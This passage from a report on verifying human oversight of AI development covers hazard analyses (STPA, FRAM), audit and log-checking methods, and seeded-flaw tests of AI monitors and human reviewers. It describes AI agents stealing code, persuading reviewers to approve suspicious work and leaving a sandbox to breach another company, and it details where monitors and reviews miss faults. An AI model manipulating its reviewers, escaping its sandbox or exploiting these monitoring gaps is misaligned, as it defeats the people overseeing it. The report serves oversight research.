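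The analysis covered 13 control loops and produced more than 100 proposed measures. It included 25 scenarios caused by inadequate feedback. One of the reported totals is 69, but the categories under it add up to 83. The missing bad news is better evidence of the method's value than the number of scenarios, because testing the models' accuracy would not have revealed it.

### What analysts found from public documents

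Researchers have mostly had to apply STPA to frontier AI companies without access to them. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed a published sketch of a safety case. The sketch concerns an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness that does research inside the company that built it and might steal confidential code. Mylius listed 18 hazards and worked through one as a demonstration.

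Mylius found that one of the control actions, an order to shut the agent down, could be unsafe in all four ways. In one scenario, staff detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because they are under pressure to finish important research. They persuade themselves that extra monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. The detector and the shutdown mechanism both work, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

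In another scenario, the agent persuades the person who checks its work to approve something suspicious. This requires both a person who can be persuaded and a way for the agent to present its case, so studying only the person or only the software would miss part of the explanation. Mylius suggests that a safety case should address such causes. However, the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it doesn't show that STPA would find many in a company's finished safety case.

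*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains a table of reasons why people might lose control of an AI system. The analysis covers one simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI. It covers only the system's operation, not its training.

Many of the reasons concern the people in charge. An organisation may refuse to switch a system off because it depends on the system's revenue or service, or because executives have staked their reputations on it. People may be too slow to control an AI that acts much faster than they do, or they may rely on an outdated idea of what it can do. A period without accidents may convince them that a safeguard was unnecessary when they had been lucky. Tests of the AI alone would miss all of these except perhaps the difference in speed.

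Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in online chats. They found it straightforward to use, and many of its rows applied. That shows the table can prompt ideas, but because the agency was invented, the exercise couldn't test whether the table helps find real faults.

Carlucci and colleagues came closest to the subject of this report, because they analysed AI coding agents used inside a frontier company. They modelled a generic company on published safety policies, system cards, risk reports and laws. One of their methods, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is related to STPA and is used to find gaps in a written plan. For each control action, they recorded who takes it, what it controls and how that person or system learns the result.

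The documents describe access controls, sandboxes and monitors in some detail but are much vaguer about who keeps the underlying rules up to date. A sandbox may enforce its settings perfectly even if nobody is assigned to review the accumulated exceptions. Carlucci and colleagues also found no named person or team responsible for four control actions: maintaining the model's access rules, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls, and reporting incidents to the regulator. They claim only that the public record doesn't show who does these jobs, not that companies have nobody doing them.

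They also conclude that the documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. This seems too strong, because their table gives an executive safety officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The narrower gap is probably that the documents don't specify who can quickly reduce a model's deployment after something goes wrong. OpenAI has since published its rule for pausing reinforcement learning after a serious alert, which fills part of the gap for training but not for internal deployment.

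Analyzing a generic company can also give misleading results. The generic company may have a gap that no real company has, or it may include a safeguard that one developer has published, which hides the fact that another developer lacks it. Someone using the results inside a company would have to check each one against that company's actual arrangements.

Carlucci and colleagues also applied STPA itself to a simple structure with three controllers: safety and security staff, a software engineer and the AI agent. They found that an order to stop the agent could come too late if the approval procedure was slow or the warning was delayed. All three studies based on documents therefore found that a stop order could come too late, but they weren't fully independent, because Fillingham worked on two of them and Mylius gave advice or comments on both.

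### FRAM and how people actually work

STPA examines whether a control structure could fail to keep a process safe. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel described in a 2012 book, is better suited to a structure that is sound on paper but gradually becomes less safe in ordinary use. The analyst divides the work into functions and describes up to six aspects of each. For the review of a proposed code change, they might be:

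- **Input:** what starts the function or is changed by it, here the proposed code.
- **Output:** the result, here a decision to merge or reject the code.
- **Precondition:** what must be true beforehand, such as that the automated tests have passed.
- **Resource:** what the function uses, such as the reviewer's time.
- **Control:** what regulates it, such as the review rules and a risk score from the AI monitor.
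- **Time:** any limits on timing, such as a release on Friday.

Functions are connected when the output of one becomes an aspect of another. For example, the monitor's output is a control on the code review. The analyst then asks how much each output normally varies and what happens if several vary in an unhelpful direction together. If the risk score is late, the explanation that comes with the code is persuasive and the release deadline is close, a reviewer may approve something that would have worried them earlier in the week, even though nobody has broken a rule.

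FRAM depends on the difference between work as imagined and work as done. Work as imagined is the job as its designers and managers picture it, usually as the written procedure describes it. Work as done is what people actually do, including their shortcuts and the adjustments they make when the procedure doesn't fit. In the earlier mapping example, the procedure called for employees to use the checkpoint that Evaluation had tested, but Platform switched on a later one. A company may also require developers to approve an agent's actions as it works, but developers "often auto-approve some code changes and simple commands", according to a 2025 Anthropic report quoted by Carlucci and colleagues.

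They applied FRAM to six functions in their generic company and found four ways in which oversight could weaken without anything failing.

In the first, several safeguards weaken together. Managers relax alert thresholds to reduce false alarms, add exceptions to permissions, and leave the review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision may be sensible, but the same pressures drive them all. Suppose three independent checks each catch 90% of faults, so one fault in 1,000 passes all three. If each check's catch rate falls to 80%, eight in 1,000 get through. Someone who examined one check at a time would see its misses double and could overlook the eightfold increase in released faults.

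The second can happen overnight. A company gives its staff a new model, but the monitors and review rules still suit the old one.

In the third, an agent's code gradually becomes the standard for judging its later code. The agent writes tests and documentation, people merge them, and reviewers and automated checks later use them as a reference for what looks normal. If the agent tends to overlook a certain security problem, its tests may miss it too.

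The fourth concerns the order in which a reviewer reads an agent's code and the explanation submitted with it. Someone who reads the explanation first may check whether the code does what the agent claims instead of asking whether the code should be there. Carlucci and colleagues think this could affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. A company could test this by withholding the explanation until the reviewer has looked at the code, then comparing the faults reviewers find with each order.

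There is little evidence that these things happen at AI companies. FRAM is meant to model work as done, which analysts have to observe. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so they modelled work as imagined. They also left the reviewer's time and the release deadline out of their formal model and discussed such pressures separately. An analysis inside a company should probably include both from the start, since human review is becoming the slowest step.

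The documents are also partly out of date. In the study, monitors review an agent's work only after it is done, so a risk score may arrive after the code has been merged. Anthropic has since described an online monitor that can block an action before it takes effect.

FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately tries to evade its monitors. Even an honest agent doesn't fit the method well, because FRAM normally treats technology as predictable, an assumption Carlucci and colleagues had to set aside.

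### Cost, reliability and evidence

The best-known argument that STPA takes a manageable amount of work comes from a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects in a service. According to the pilot's report, doing the analysis beforehand "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". However, Thomas, who helped develop STPA, co-wrote the report, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If part-time meant half-time, the work took about 800 hours, compared with 96 for a typical healthcare FMEA. That may be a small effort for a large service, but an AI company that releases a new model every few months would have to keep updating the analysis.

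Analysts also need training. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, advises practicing with a qualified instructor. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks, and suggests that a company start with one or two people and a single threat. Limiting the first analysis to one serious loss would save effort, but the analyst would still need a detailed control structure.

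AI can do some of the work of hazard analysis. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked, and a separate instance to group them into about 30 types. They warn that using a model may have affected which scenarios they considered. The risk is greater if a company uses its own model to list the ways people could lose control of that model. It would be safer for people to write their own list first and then use the model's list to look for anything they missed.

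Different analysts will get different results, depending on how they define an action. Mylius includes a shutdown that lasts too long among the unsafe actions, while Carlucci and colleagues leave duration blank for an order to stop an AI agent. The difference is understandable, since Mylius's shutdown affects a whole deployment and theirs ends one running copy. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that others can review the list for gaps. This makes it easier to see how analysts reached a result, but it doesn't establish whether another team would reach the same one. None of these studies had two teams analyse the same AI system independently.

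STPA and FRAM don't produce probabilities either. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because they had no incident histories or figures on monitoring and review. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available method for severe risks with little data. Relying on it is reasonable for a catastrophe that has never happened, and better than multiplying guesses as FMEA does. But a company still has to decide what to fix first, and it can measure some of what matters, such as how long alerts take to reach a person and how many old permission exceptions are still in force.

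The most important gap is that none of these studies measured whether an AI developer had fewer incidents after using either method. They also didn't include a component-by-component analysis of the same systems, so their claims about what it would miss rest on plausible but untested reasoning. A company could test this by giving the same plans to two teams, one using STPA and the other using its normal risk review. It could seal each team's list of predicted hazards and, a year later, compare how many of the real incidents each team had predicted and how many hours each had spent.

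## Can records show that a review took place?

Process maps and hazard analyses show where people should review something. Finding out whether they did means examining the evidence a review leaves behind, which financial auditors have a lot of practice doing. An auditor of a listed American company checks both its accounts and its controls, the steps that should prevent or catch errors in those accounts. Many controls are reviews by managers, so the auditor faces much the same problem as someone checking whether a head of safety really reviewed a model.

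### How auditors test a review

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees these auditors, and its standard for auditing controls, *AS 2201*, separates design effectiveness from operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would prevent or detect serious errors when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as written. The control operates effectively if people with that competence and authority do carry it out that way.

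Suppose a company's policy requires the head of safety to read a model's average test scores. If the averages can't show that a third of the test machines crashed, the design is ineffective, however carefully she reads them. Requiring her to read 50 randomly chosen transcripts might be a good design, but it fails in operation if she skips them whenever a launch is close. It makes sense to test the design first, because there is little point in proving that someone performed a check that couldn't have worked.

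The standard ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, starting with the weakest:

1. Asking. The auditor asks the head of safety how she reviews a release.
2. Observing. The auditor watches her review one.
3. Inspecting records. The auditor looks at the report she received, her comments and the logs.
4. Redoing the check. The auditor takes the same evidence, reaches an independent judgment and compares it with hers.

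An auditor can't conclude that a control works just by asking about it. Observation covers only the occasions when the auditor is present, and most people read more carefully when somebody is watching.

Redoing the check is the best test of whether a review reached the right answer, but it is weaker evidence that the review took place. If the model was fine, a head of safety who signed without reading anything would reach the same conclusion as an auditor who read everything. An auditor who wants to know whether the review happened and whether it was right also needs the records.

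A signature is poor evidence that a review took place. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns that confirming a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review was effective. In its example, a company has four branches, and each branch's financial controller compares expenses with the forecast and the previous year every month, investigates any difference above a set threshold, and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. The auditor assesses whether the threshold is low enough to catch a serious error. For selected months, the auditor also repeats the analysis with the controller's figures and checks whether the controller found and resolved the same differences. The auditor then sits in on some of the meetings with the chief financial officer or reads summaries of them, and looks at what the company corrected.

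An auditor of an AI release could check the records for whether the reviewer asked about notable changes in test results. Suppose one checkpoint of a model never completed a hacking task and the next completed it in three runs out of ten. If the head of safety received both results and asked nothing about the change, her review was probably weak, even if she filled in every field of the review form.

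The auditor also has to test the report itself. The PCAOB's inspectors found that some audit firms had tested a manager's review without testing the software that produced the figures the manager relied on. At an AI company, that software might be a scoring script or an agent that summarises transcripts. The alert also warns auditors not to infer that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts. By the same reasoning, a year without a serious incident is weak evidence that an AI company's reviews work.

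Even professional auditors often do a poor job of checking a company's controls. In one round of inspections covering eight firms, the PCAOB found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinion on those controls in 46 of 309 audits (15%). It found less serious deficiencies in another 16%.

### How many approvals to check

Auditors usually check a sample of approvals rather than all of them. Suppose an auditor picks 25 at random and finds that every one followed the procedure. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If each approval has a probability *p* of being a failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* approvals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

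*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an auditor checks 25 approvals and finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 11% at 95% confidence. The bound falls to about 5% with 60 approvals and 1% with 299. Dividing 3 by the number of approvals gives a rough estimate of it. If the auditor finds one failure among the 25, the upper bound rises to about 18%. Under AS 2201, one failure doesn't necessarily make a control ineffective, because an effective control can have some deviations.

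The formula assumes that the auditor chooses at random from a much larger number of approvals. A developer that makes ten major release decisions a year should have all ten examined. Sampling is more useful for frequent decisions, such as approvals of code changes.

Random samples can also miss failures that occur together. Suppose a company makes 1,000 approvals in a year, and staff skip the review for 20 of them during one busy launch week. A random sample of 60 approvals has nearly a 30% chance of including none of those 20. It would be better to sample launch weeks separately, because that is when staff have the strongest reason to skip reviews.

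Old samples also become weaker evidence. The PCAOB criticised auditors who tested controls three to six months before year-end and then only asked whether anything had changed. An AI company can replace its model, its monitors and half of a review team in that time.

The upper bound applies only to what the auditor checked. If the auditor looked for a signature on each of 60 approvals and found them all, probably no more than 5% of approvals lack a signature. It is still possible that nobody read any of the reports.

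### Rebuilding the process from event logs

Process mining lets an auditor look at every case instead of a sample. It uses event logs, in which each entry has at least a case number, an activity and a time, such as "release 17, approval, 14:05 on 3 March". The software groups the entries by case, puts them in order and draws the sequence of steps each case actually followed.

Conformance checking compares these routes with the procedure. For instance, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to internal deployment, so a conformance check could look for any deployment without a completed review before it.

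A common technique is token replay, which works a bit like moving counters around a board game. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains the steps. The software starts with one token at the beginning of the process model. Each activity in the log consumes the token left by the activity before it and produces a new token for the next one. If an activity occurs but its token isn't there, because someone skipped the previous step, the software adds a "missing" token and carries on. Tokens that no activity has consumed by the end are "remaining". The software then calculates a fitness score:

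fitness = ½ × (1 − missing ÷ consumed) + ½ × (1 − remaining ÷ produced)

Suppose a release has four steps: evaluate, review, approve and release. The log for one model has entries for all of them except review. Under the counting rules in *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019), the starting token counts as produced, and a missing token also counts as consumed once an activity uses it.

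| Event | Consumed | Produced | Missing | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve, without a review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Release | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining token is the one "evaluate" produced for the review that never happened. The fitness is ½ × (1 − ¼) + ½ × (1 − ¼), or 0.75. A log with all four steps in order has no missing or remaining tokens, so it scores 1.

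The score does not reflect how much each step matters. Skipping the approval instead of the review would also give 0.75. If staff reviewed the model only after approving it, the release would score 0.8, although a review at that point may be no more useful than no review. A company could also raise its score by describing the process in more detail. If it divided the same release into 20 steps and still skipped the review, the score would be 0.95.

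A skipped review is even harder to see in an average. If one release in 100 skipped the review and the others followed all four steps, the fitness for the whole log would be 0.998. The auditor should therefore list the missing tokens and see where they occurred. *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (2020) says that the original software for token replay had measures for individual points in the process. These would show that "approve" had started without a review.

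Companies may not want outsiders to read their logs. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) combines token replay with a form of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. This might eventually let someone check a company's process without seeing its secrets, but it wouldn't help if the log itself was wrong.

### What a release record should contain

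A log entry for "review" may mean only that somebody clicked a button, so an auditor would want several kinds of record to judge whether a person really reviewed an AI release.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprints of the evaluated and released checkpoints | Whether the company released the model it tested | Whether the tests were any good |
| Files the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the reviewer had the evidence on screen | Whether the reviewer read or understood it |
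| Times at which the evidence, review, approval and release occurred | Whether the review came after the evidence and before the release | Whether executives had already made up their minds |
| Comments and replies | What the reviewer questioned and what changed as a result | What the reviewer checked and found acceptable |
| Rejections and requests for more tests | Whether the reviewer can refuse in practice | Whether the approved models deserved approval |
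| Write-once storage for all of these | Whether anyone altered the record later | Whether it was true in the first place |

Comparing fingerprints is the easiest of these checks, but companies often compress a model's weights before release to make it cheaper to run, and compression changes the fingerprint. The record then has to show which tested checkpoint the compressed file came from and whether anyone tested the model again after compression.

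Timestamps can show that a reviewer never had a piece of evidence. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed internal coding sessions about 30 minutes afterward. Suppose an engineer approves an agent's code at 10:10 and merges it at 10:12, and the monitor's risk score arrives at 10:40. A summary might list both a human review and a monitor score, even though the engineer decided without the score. The software should record these times automatically, because people who fill in a form at the end of the day tend to write down the order in which things should have happened.

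The write-once storage that OpenAI recommends for agents' transcripts would also protect human reviewers' records from later changes. In 2016 the PCAOB warned auditors that improperly altering documents in connection with an inspection could lead to severe penalties (Whitehouse, 2016). It later gave them less time to complete their files, partly to reduce the opportunity for improper changes (Federal Register, 2024). An AI company could likewise seal a release record on the day of the release, before anyone knows whether the model will cause trouble.

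Software teams already keep some of these records. With two-person code review, the system that stores the code blocks a change until someone other than its author approves it, and logs who approved which version. Depending on their settings, some systems can let an author edit the code after approval without getting a new one. Also, if an engineer asks an AI agent to write some code and then approves it, the system may count the agent as the author and the engineer as the independent reviewer, even though the only person who has looked at the code is the one who requested it.

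Code review doesn't prove that the software a company runs came from the code people reviewed. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, helps by having the system that builds a program record which source code it used and how it did the build. At the lowest build level, the record only has to exist. At the next level, a hosted build service signs it, and at the highest, the service must also be protected well enough that its users can't easily forge the record.

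An AI developer could extend the idea by signing a record that links a released model to its checkpoint, its training code and its test report. Such a record would expose the switch from checkpoint 41 to checkpoint 42 in the earlier mapping example.

OpenAI has begun to share some records with outsiders. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it plans to give Apollo Research selected checkpoints, evaluation results, flagged behaviours and "training intervention records". The published list doesn't specifically mention logs of what OpenAI's own reviewers opened or rejected, which would be the most direct evidence of human review.

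### Surgical checklists on paper and on video

The World Health Organization introduced its surgical safety checklist in 2008. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity and allergies. Hospitals record whether the team did this, and researchers have compared those records with what happened in the room.

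Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, studied video of 45 operations in one operating room in Copenhagen. According to the medical records, teams completed an average of 89% of the hospital's 28-item checklist, but on video they completed 47%. The records showed a final pause in 93% of operations, compared with 80% on video, so staff recorded at least six final pauses that never took place.

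The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. A nurse's silent check of the patient's wristband would not count, so the video figure may understate how much the teams checked. However, the teams knew about the cameras and may have been more careful than usual. The study covers a single room, so its numbers don't give a general rate of false records.

Researchers elsewhere have found gaps of different sizes. Salgado, Barber and Danic audio-recorded checklists at an American hospital. The hospital had previously reported 97.6% compliance, but the recordings showed that teams precisely followed the checklist only 73.6% of the time, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

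Asking staff gives an even more favorable picture. *The Gap between Individual Perception and Compliance* reports a survey in which 99.4% of 171 respondents said they used the checklist. An independent audit found that teams used it in 93.1% of operations and completed 57.2% of it when they did. The staff may have answered honestly, since a surgeon who completes half of a checklist does use it. Only about a fifth of the staff answered the survey, and those who liked the checklist may have been more willing to reply.

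*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) explains how false checklist entries came about at a large Canadian hospital. The researchers observed 51 operations and interviewed nurses. The nurses often ticked every box before the operation, including those for a final discussion that teams rarely held.

The nurses had understandable reasons. The hospital wanted 100% of charts to be complete. If a nurse left a box empty, the system could send an error notice weeks later, sometimes to a colleague who hadn't been in the room. The form highlighted "yes" in red, and many nurses thought they couldn't choose "no" or didn't know it was an option. The surgeons generally led the checklist, but the nurses had to vouch for it and had little power to make a surgeon stop.

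An AI company could easily build the same system by accident. If the release software won't proceed until an engineer ticks "transcripts reviewed", and the engineer has no practical way to enter "not reviewed", the company will get a tick for every release whether or not anyone reviewed the transcripts. The software should accept "not done" as an ordinary answer and ask for a reason, and the company shouldn't automatically blame the engineer. The timing of the Canadian entries would also have shown that they were false, because a nurse can't truthfully confirm a discussion that hasn't happened yet. But nobody audited the hospital's reported data at the time of the study.

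### Missing and false records in aircraft manufacture

Aircraft makers keep detailed inspection records, but the records still have gaps. In January 2024 a panel known as a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that all four bolts that should have secured the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that nearby rivets could be repaired. Boeing's procedure required them to record this, which would have led to an inspection after they closed the plug. Nobody made the record, so the inspection didn't take place.

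A conformance check would probably not have found this. The log had no entry for removing or reinstalling the plug, so the plug appeared untouched since its last inspection. Noticing the gap would have required comparing the log with other evidence, such as messages about the rivets or photographs of the open plug. Similarly, if a researcher retrained a model outside the normal system, the release log could look perfect because it contained no trace of the extra training.

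Inspection records can also be false. In April 2024 Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration that it might not have completed required inspections where the wings join the body on some 787s. The manager of the 787 programme told employees that several people had recorded a required test as complete without performing it. Boeing found out because another employee noticed something odd and reported it.

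These cases show that strict record-keeping rules don't guarantee true records, even in an industry where false ones can lead to prosecution. They don't show how common false records are, since investigators looked closely at the door plug only because it fell off.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

Some patterns in a log suggest that people approve things without thinking about them. None is proof, and each has an innocent explanation that an auditor can check.

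Very short reviews are the easiest to spot. A 9,000-word test report normally takes about 36 minutes to read, so an approver who had it open for four minutes can't have read all of it in that time. But she may have read a draft the day before, printed it, or spent the previous week working with the people who ran the tests. In Copenhagen, the median pause before the first surgical cut lasted 42 seconds for eight checklist items, or about five seconds each. That is enough time to confirm a patient's name but not to discuss what might go wrong. A long review doesn't prove care either, because the approver may have left the file open while doing something else.

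A reviewer who never rejects anything also looks suspicious. If 5% of requests deserved rejection, a careful reviewer would have a 36% chance of rejecting none of 20 requests, but less than a 1% chance of rejecting none of 100. An auditor rarely knows the true percentage, though. Teams may also discuss their plans with the reviewer and fix problems before they make a formal request, so she can have a great deal of influence without rejecting anything. Earlier drafts and messages would show this. If they show no changes either, the auditor should find out whether anyone at the company believes she could say no.

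Approvals in batches are another warning sign. A manager who approves 30 requests in eight minutes spends an average of 16 seconds on each. He may have read them earlier, in which case the log should show that he opened the files, or a committee may have decided on them at a meeting, in which case there should be minutes. Ticks that are too uniform are also a warning sign. In 31 of the 45 Copenhagen records, staff had ticked the same 12 of the 15 items for the first pause. Video of all 45 operations showed that teams completed only 40% of the items for that pause.

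These signs become less useful once reviewers know they are being measured. If a company questions every review shorter than ten minutes, many reviewers will soon make theirs last just over ten. AI agents make the signs easier to fake, because a reviewer can have an agent open every file and draft sensible comments, and the log may attribute all of it to the reviewer. It is probably better to use the signs to decide whom to talk to than to set targets for them. An auditor could ask a reviewer to explain a recent decision and say which result worried her most, then compare her answers with the evidence she had.

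Even that conversation can't show whether a very fast reviewer is careless or good at the job. An experienced engineer may spot in two minutes a fault that a beginner would miss in an hour. To find out, the company would have to give the reviewer work with known faults and count how many the reviewer catches.

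## How can one test whether reviewers would catch a fault?

A seeded-flaw test measures how many faults a reviewer misses. The tester hides known faults in the real work, keeps a secret list of them, and counts how many the reviewer reports. If the tester hid 20 faults and the reviewer reported 14 of them, the miss rate is 30%.

The same test gives a rough estimate of how many real faults nobody has found. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this for software in the early 1970s. Suppose reviewers find 35 real bugs in addition to the 14 seeded ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as seeded ones, 35 is about 70% of the total, so the program had about 50 real bugs and about 15 remain. If the seeded bugs are easier to find, more than 15 remain.

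### Fake weapons and laboratory samples

Pistillo and colleagues point to two fields in which US regulators already require such tests: airport security and clinical laboratories.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. A screener who spots one presses a button and learns that it was a test. This lets the agency measure each screener's detection rate in ordinary working conditions without bringing a real weapon near an aircraft, though it doesn't publish the rates. The test is only useful if somebody collects the results, and in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, urged the TSA to make sure its testing data were complete and to use them fully.

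A test image on a screen tests one person at one step, whereas a covert test covers the whole checkpoint, because an undercover tester walks through it with a fake weapon. ABC News reported in June 2015 that government testers had got through in 67 of 70 attempts, a miss rate of about 96%. In one attempt, a machine raised the alarm but the officer who then searched the tester didn't find the fake explosive, a failure that no screener's score on test images would have revealed. ABC News put the failure rate in a 2017 round at around 80%. The government keeps the full results secret, and testers who know how checkpoints work are probably harder to catch than most smugglers.

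An AI company could slip a flawed transcript into a reviewer's queue, or submit a flawed code change at the start of the normal process and see whether anything stops it. For the second test, the company also needs a way to withdraw the change automatically if everyone approves it.

Testing programmes send laboratories samples whose correct results only the programme knows. For most regulated tests, US rules require five samples three times a year, and the laboratory has to get at least four of the five right. A laboratory that keeps failing can lose permission to run the test on patients. Staff are supposed to treat these samples like any others, but they usually know which samples are from the programme.

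Whether people know they are being tested makes a large difference. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, studied 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 methadone clinics. The clinics sent in prepared samples as if they came from patients. The laboratories' error rates ranged from 0% to 100% for samples containing cocaine and from 0% to 33% for those containing methadone. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

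The test would be worth running both when reviewers know about it and when they don't. If they miss a fault when they know, they probably lack the skill or the evidence to find it. If they find it only when they know, the likelier causes of their misses are too little time and too little attention. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded-flaw tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch flaws in real work, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

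### Rare faults and unrealistic ones

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for particular objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the seeded cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and they missed only 12% of them. A hospital that had tested its radiologists only in that session would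 have thought its screening much better than it was.

A test with only a few seeded faults gives an imprecise result, but if there are many, faults are no longer rare and reviewers become more alert. Suppose a team reviews 50 code changes a week and one of them contains a seeded fault. After a year the team has seen 52 seeded faults. If it caught 36, its true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Ten seeded faults a week would narrow the range considerably, but then a fifth of the changes it reviewed would be faulty.

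The extra alertness can itself be useful. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues gave 125 new screeners a short session with many weapons and immediate feedback. Afterward, the screeners did better than before at checking bags when weapons were rare. A company could therefore use frequent seeds for training and rare ones for measurement, as long as it doesn't report the training scores as its miss rate.

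Seeded faults also have to resemble the faults the company is worried about. An engineer who has to invent 20 bugs quickly will probably produce fairly obvious ones. Sabotage by a capable AI agent could look quite different, and nobody has a large collection of real examples to copy. A good score on invented bugs is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would catch sabotage, though a bad score is still informative, since a team that misses crude faults is unlikely to catch subtle ones.

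Past incidents are one source of realistic faults. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through its expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, according to Business Today, and more than 30 hours before the point at which they had breached Hugging Face's systems. The test used real faults, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, so its engineers already knew what they wanted it to catch. A new kind of attack would be a harder test. The reported result also doesn't show how someone on call at night would have responded to the alert.

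### The end-to-end miss rate

A company can test its AI monitors and human reviewers separately and still not know how many faults both miss. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose measuring an end-to-end miss rate, the share of seeded flaws that neither the monitors nor the reviewers identify.

If the monitor flags 90% of faults and a person recognises 70% of the faults they see, the share of faults caught overall depends on what the person is shown.

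| Arrangement | Caught out of 100 faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor alone stops whatever it flags | 90 | 10 |
| The person alone reads everything | 70 | 30 |
| The person sees only what the monitor flags | 63 | 37 |
| Both check everything, independently | 97 | 3 |

In the third arrangement the two layers are in series. The monitor passes 90 faults to the person, who recognises 70% of them, or 63. Of the 37 missed faults, the person never saw 10 and dismissed 27. If *m* is the monitor's catch rate and *h* the person's, the miss rate is 1 − *mh*.

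In the fourth arrangement, a fault gets through only if both the monitor and the person miss it. The monitor misses 10 faults, the person finds 7 of those, and 3 get through. The miss rate is (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*).

A reviewer who reads only flagged items can't catch anything the monitor missed, so the second formula, which people who praise layered protection usually have in mind, doesn't apply. Adding another layer in series makes detection worse. For example, if another AI system sorts the flags first and passes on 80% of the real faults among them, the person catches only about 50 of the 100.

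A person reviews the monitor's flags to filter out false alarms. With about 100,000 flags a week, Anthropic couldn't sensibly stop work for each one. But the reviewer also dismisses some genuine alarms. A company can miss fewer of these by keeping the activity paused whenever the reviewer is unsure, though this disrupts far more work when there are thousands of alarms than when there are few.

Reporting the catch rate for each layer also helps, because the total doesn't show which layer to fix. In the series arrangement, improving the monitor from 90% to 99% would cut the misses only from 37 to 31. Improving the person, who is the weaker layer, from 70% to 90% would cut them to 19.

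The figure of 3% also assumes that the monitor and the person miss faults independently, which is doubtful. The 10 faults that the monitor misses may be subtle ones, which people also find harder to catch. If the person finds 2 of those 10 rather than 7, and 68 of the other 90, the person's overall catch rate is still 70%, but 8% of faults get through instead of 3%. Measuring each layer alone would give the same two catch rates in both cases, so the company has to run the same seeds past both layers and record which layers catch each seed.

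People can't read everything agents do. Reading a small random sample of unflagged work, as suggested earlier, would help a company write more realistic seeds but would hardly change the miss rate. If people read one unflagged transcript in 1,000, they would catch about seven more faults in every 100,000.

Pistillo and colleagues want seeds placed across all of the agents' activity, including the parts that no monitor covers. OpenAI, for example, reports monitoring in "most" settings. If monitors covered 95% of the activity in the example and people saw only what the monitors flagged, the miss rate would rise from 37% to about 40%.

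### The people behind the monitors

Apollo Research has tested some monitors this way. It planted failures of varying severity in real records of agents' work, then measured what Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review missed. Both monitors check coding agents' actions without waiting for a person.

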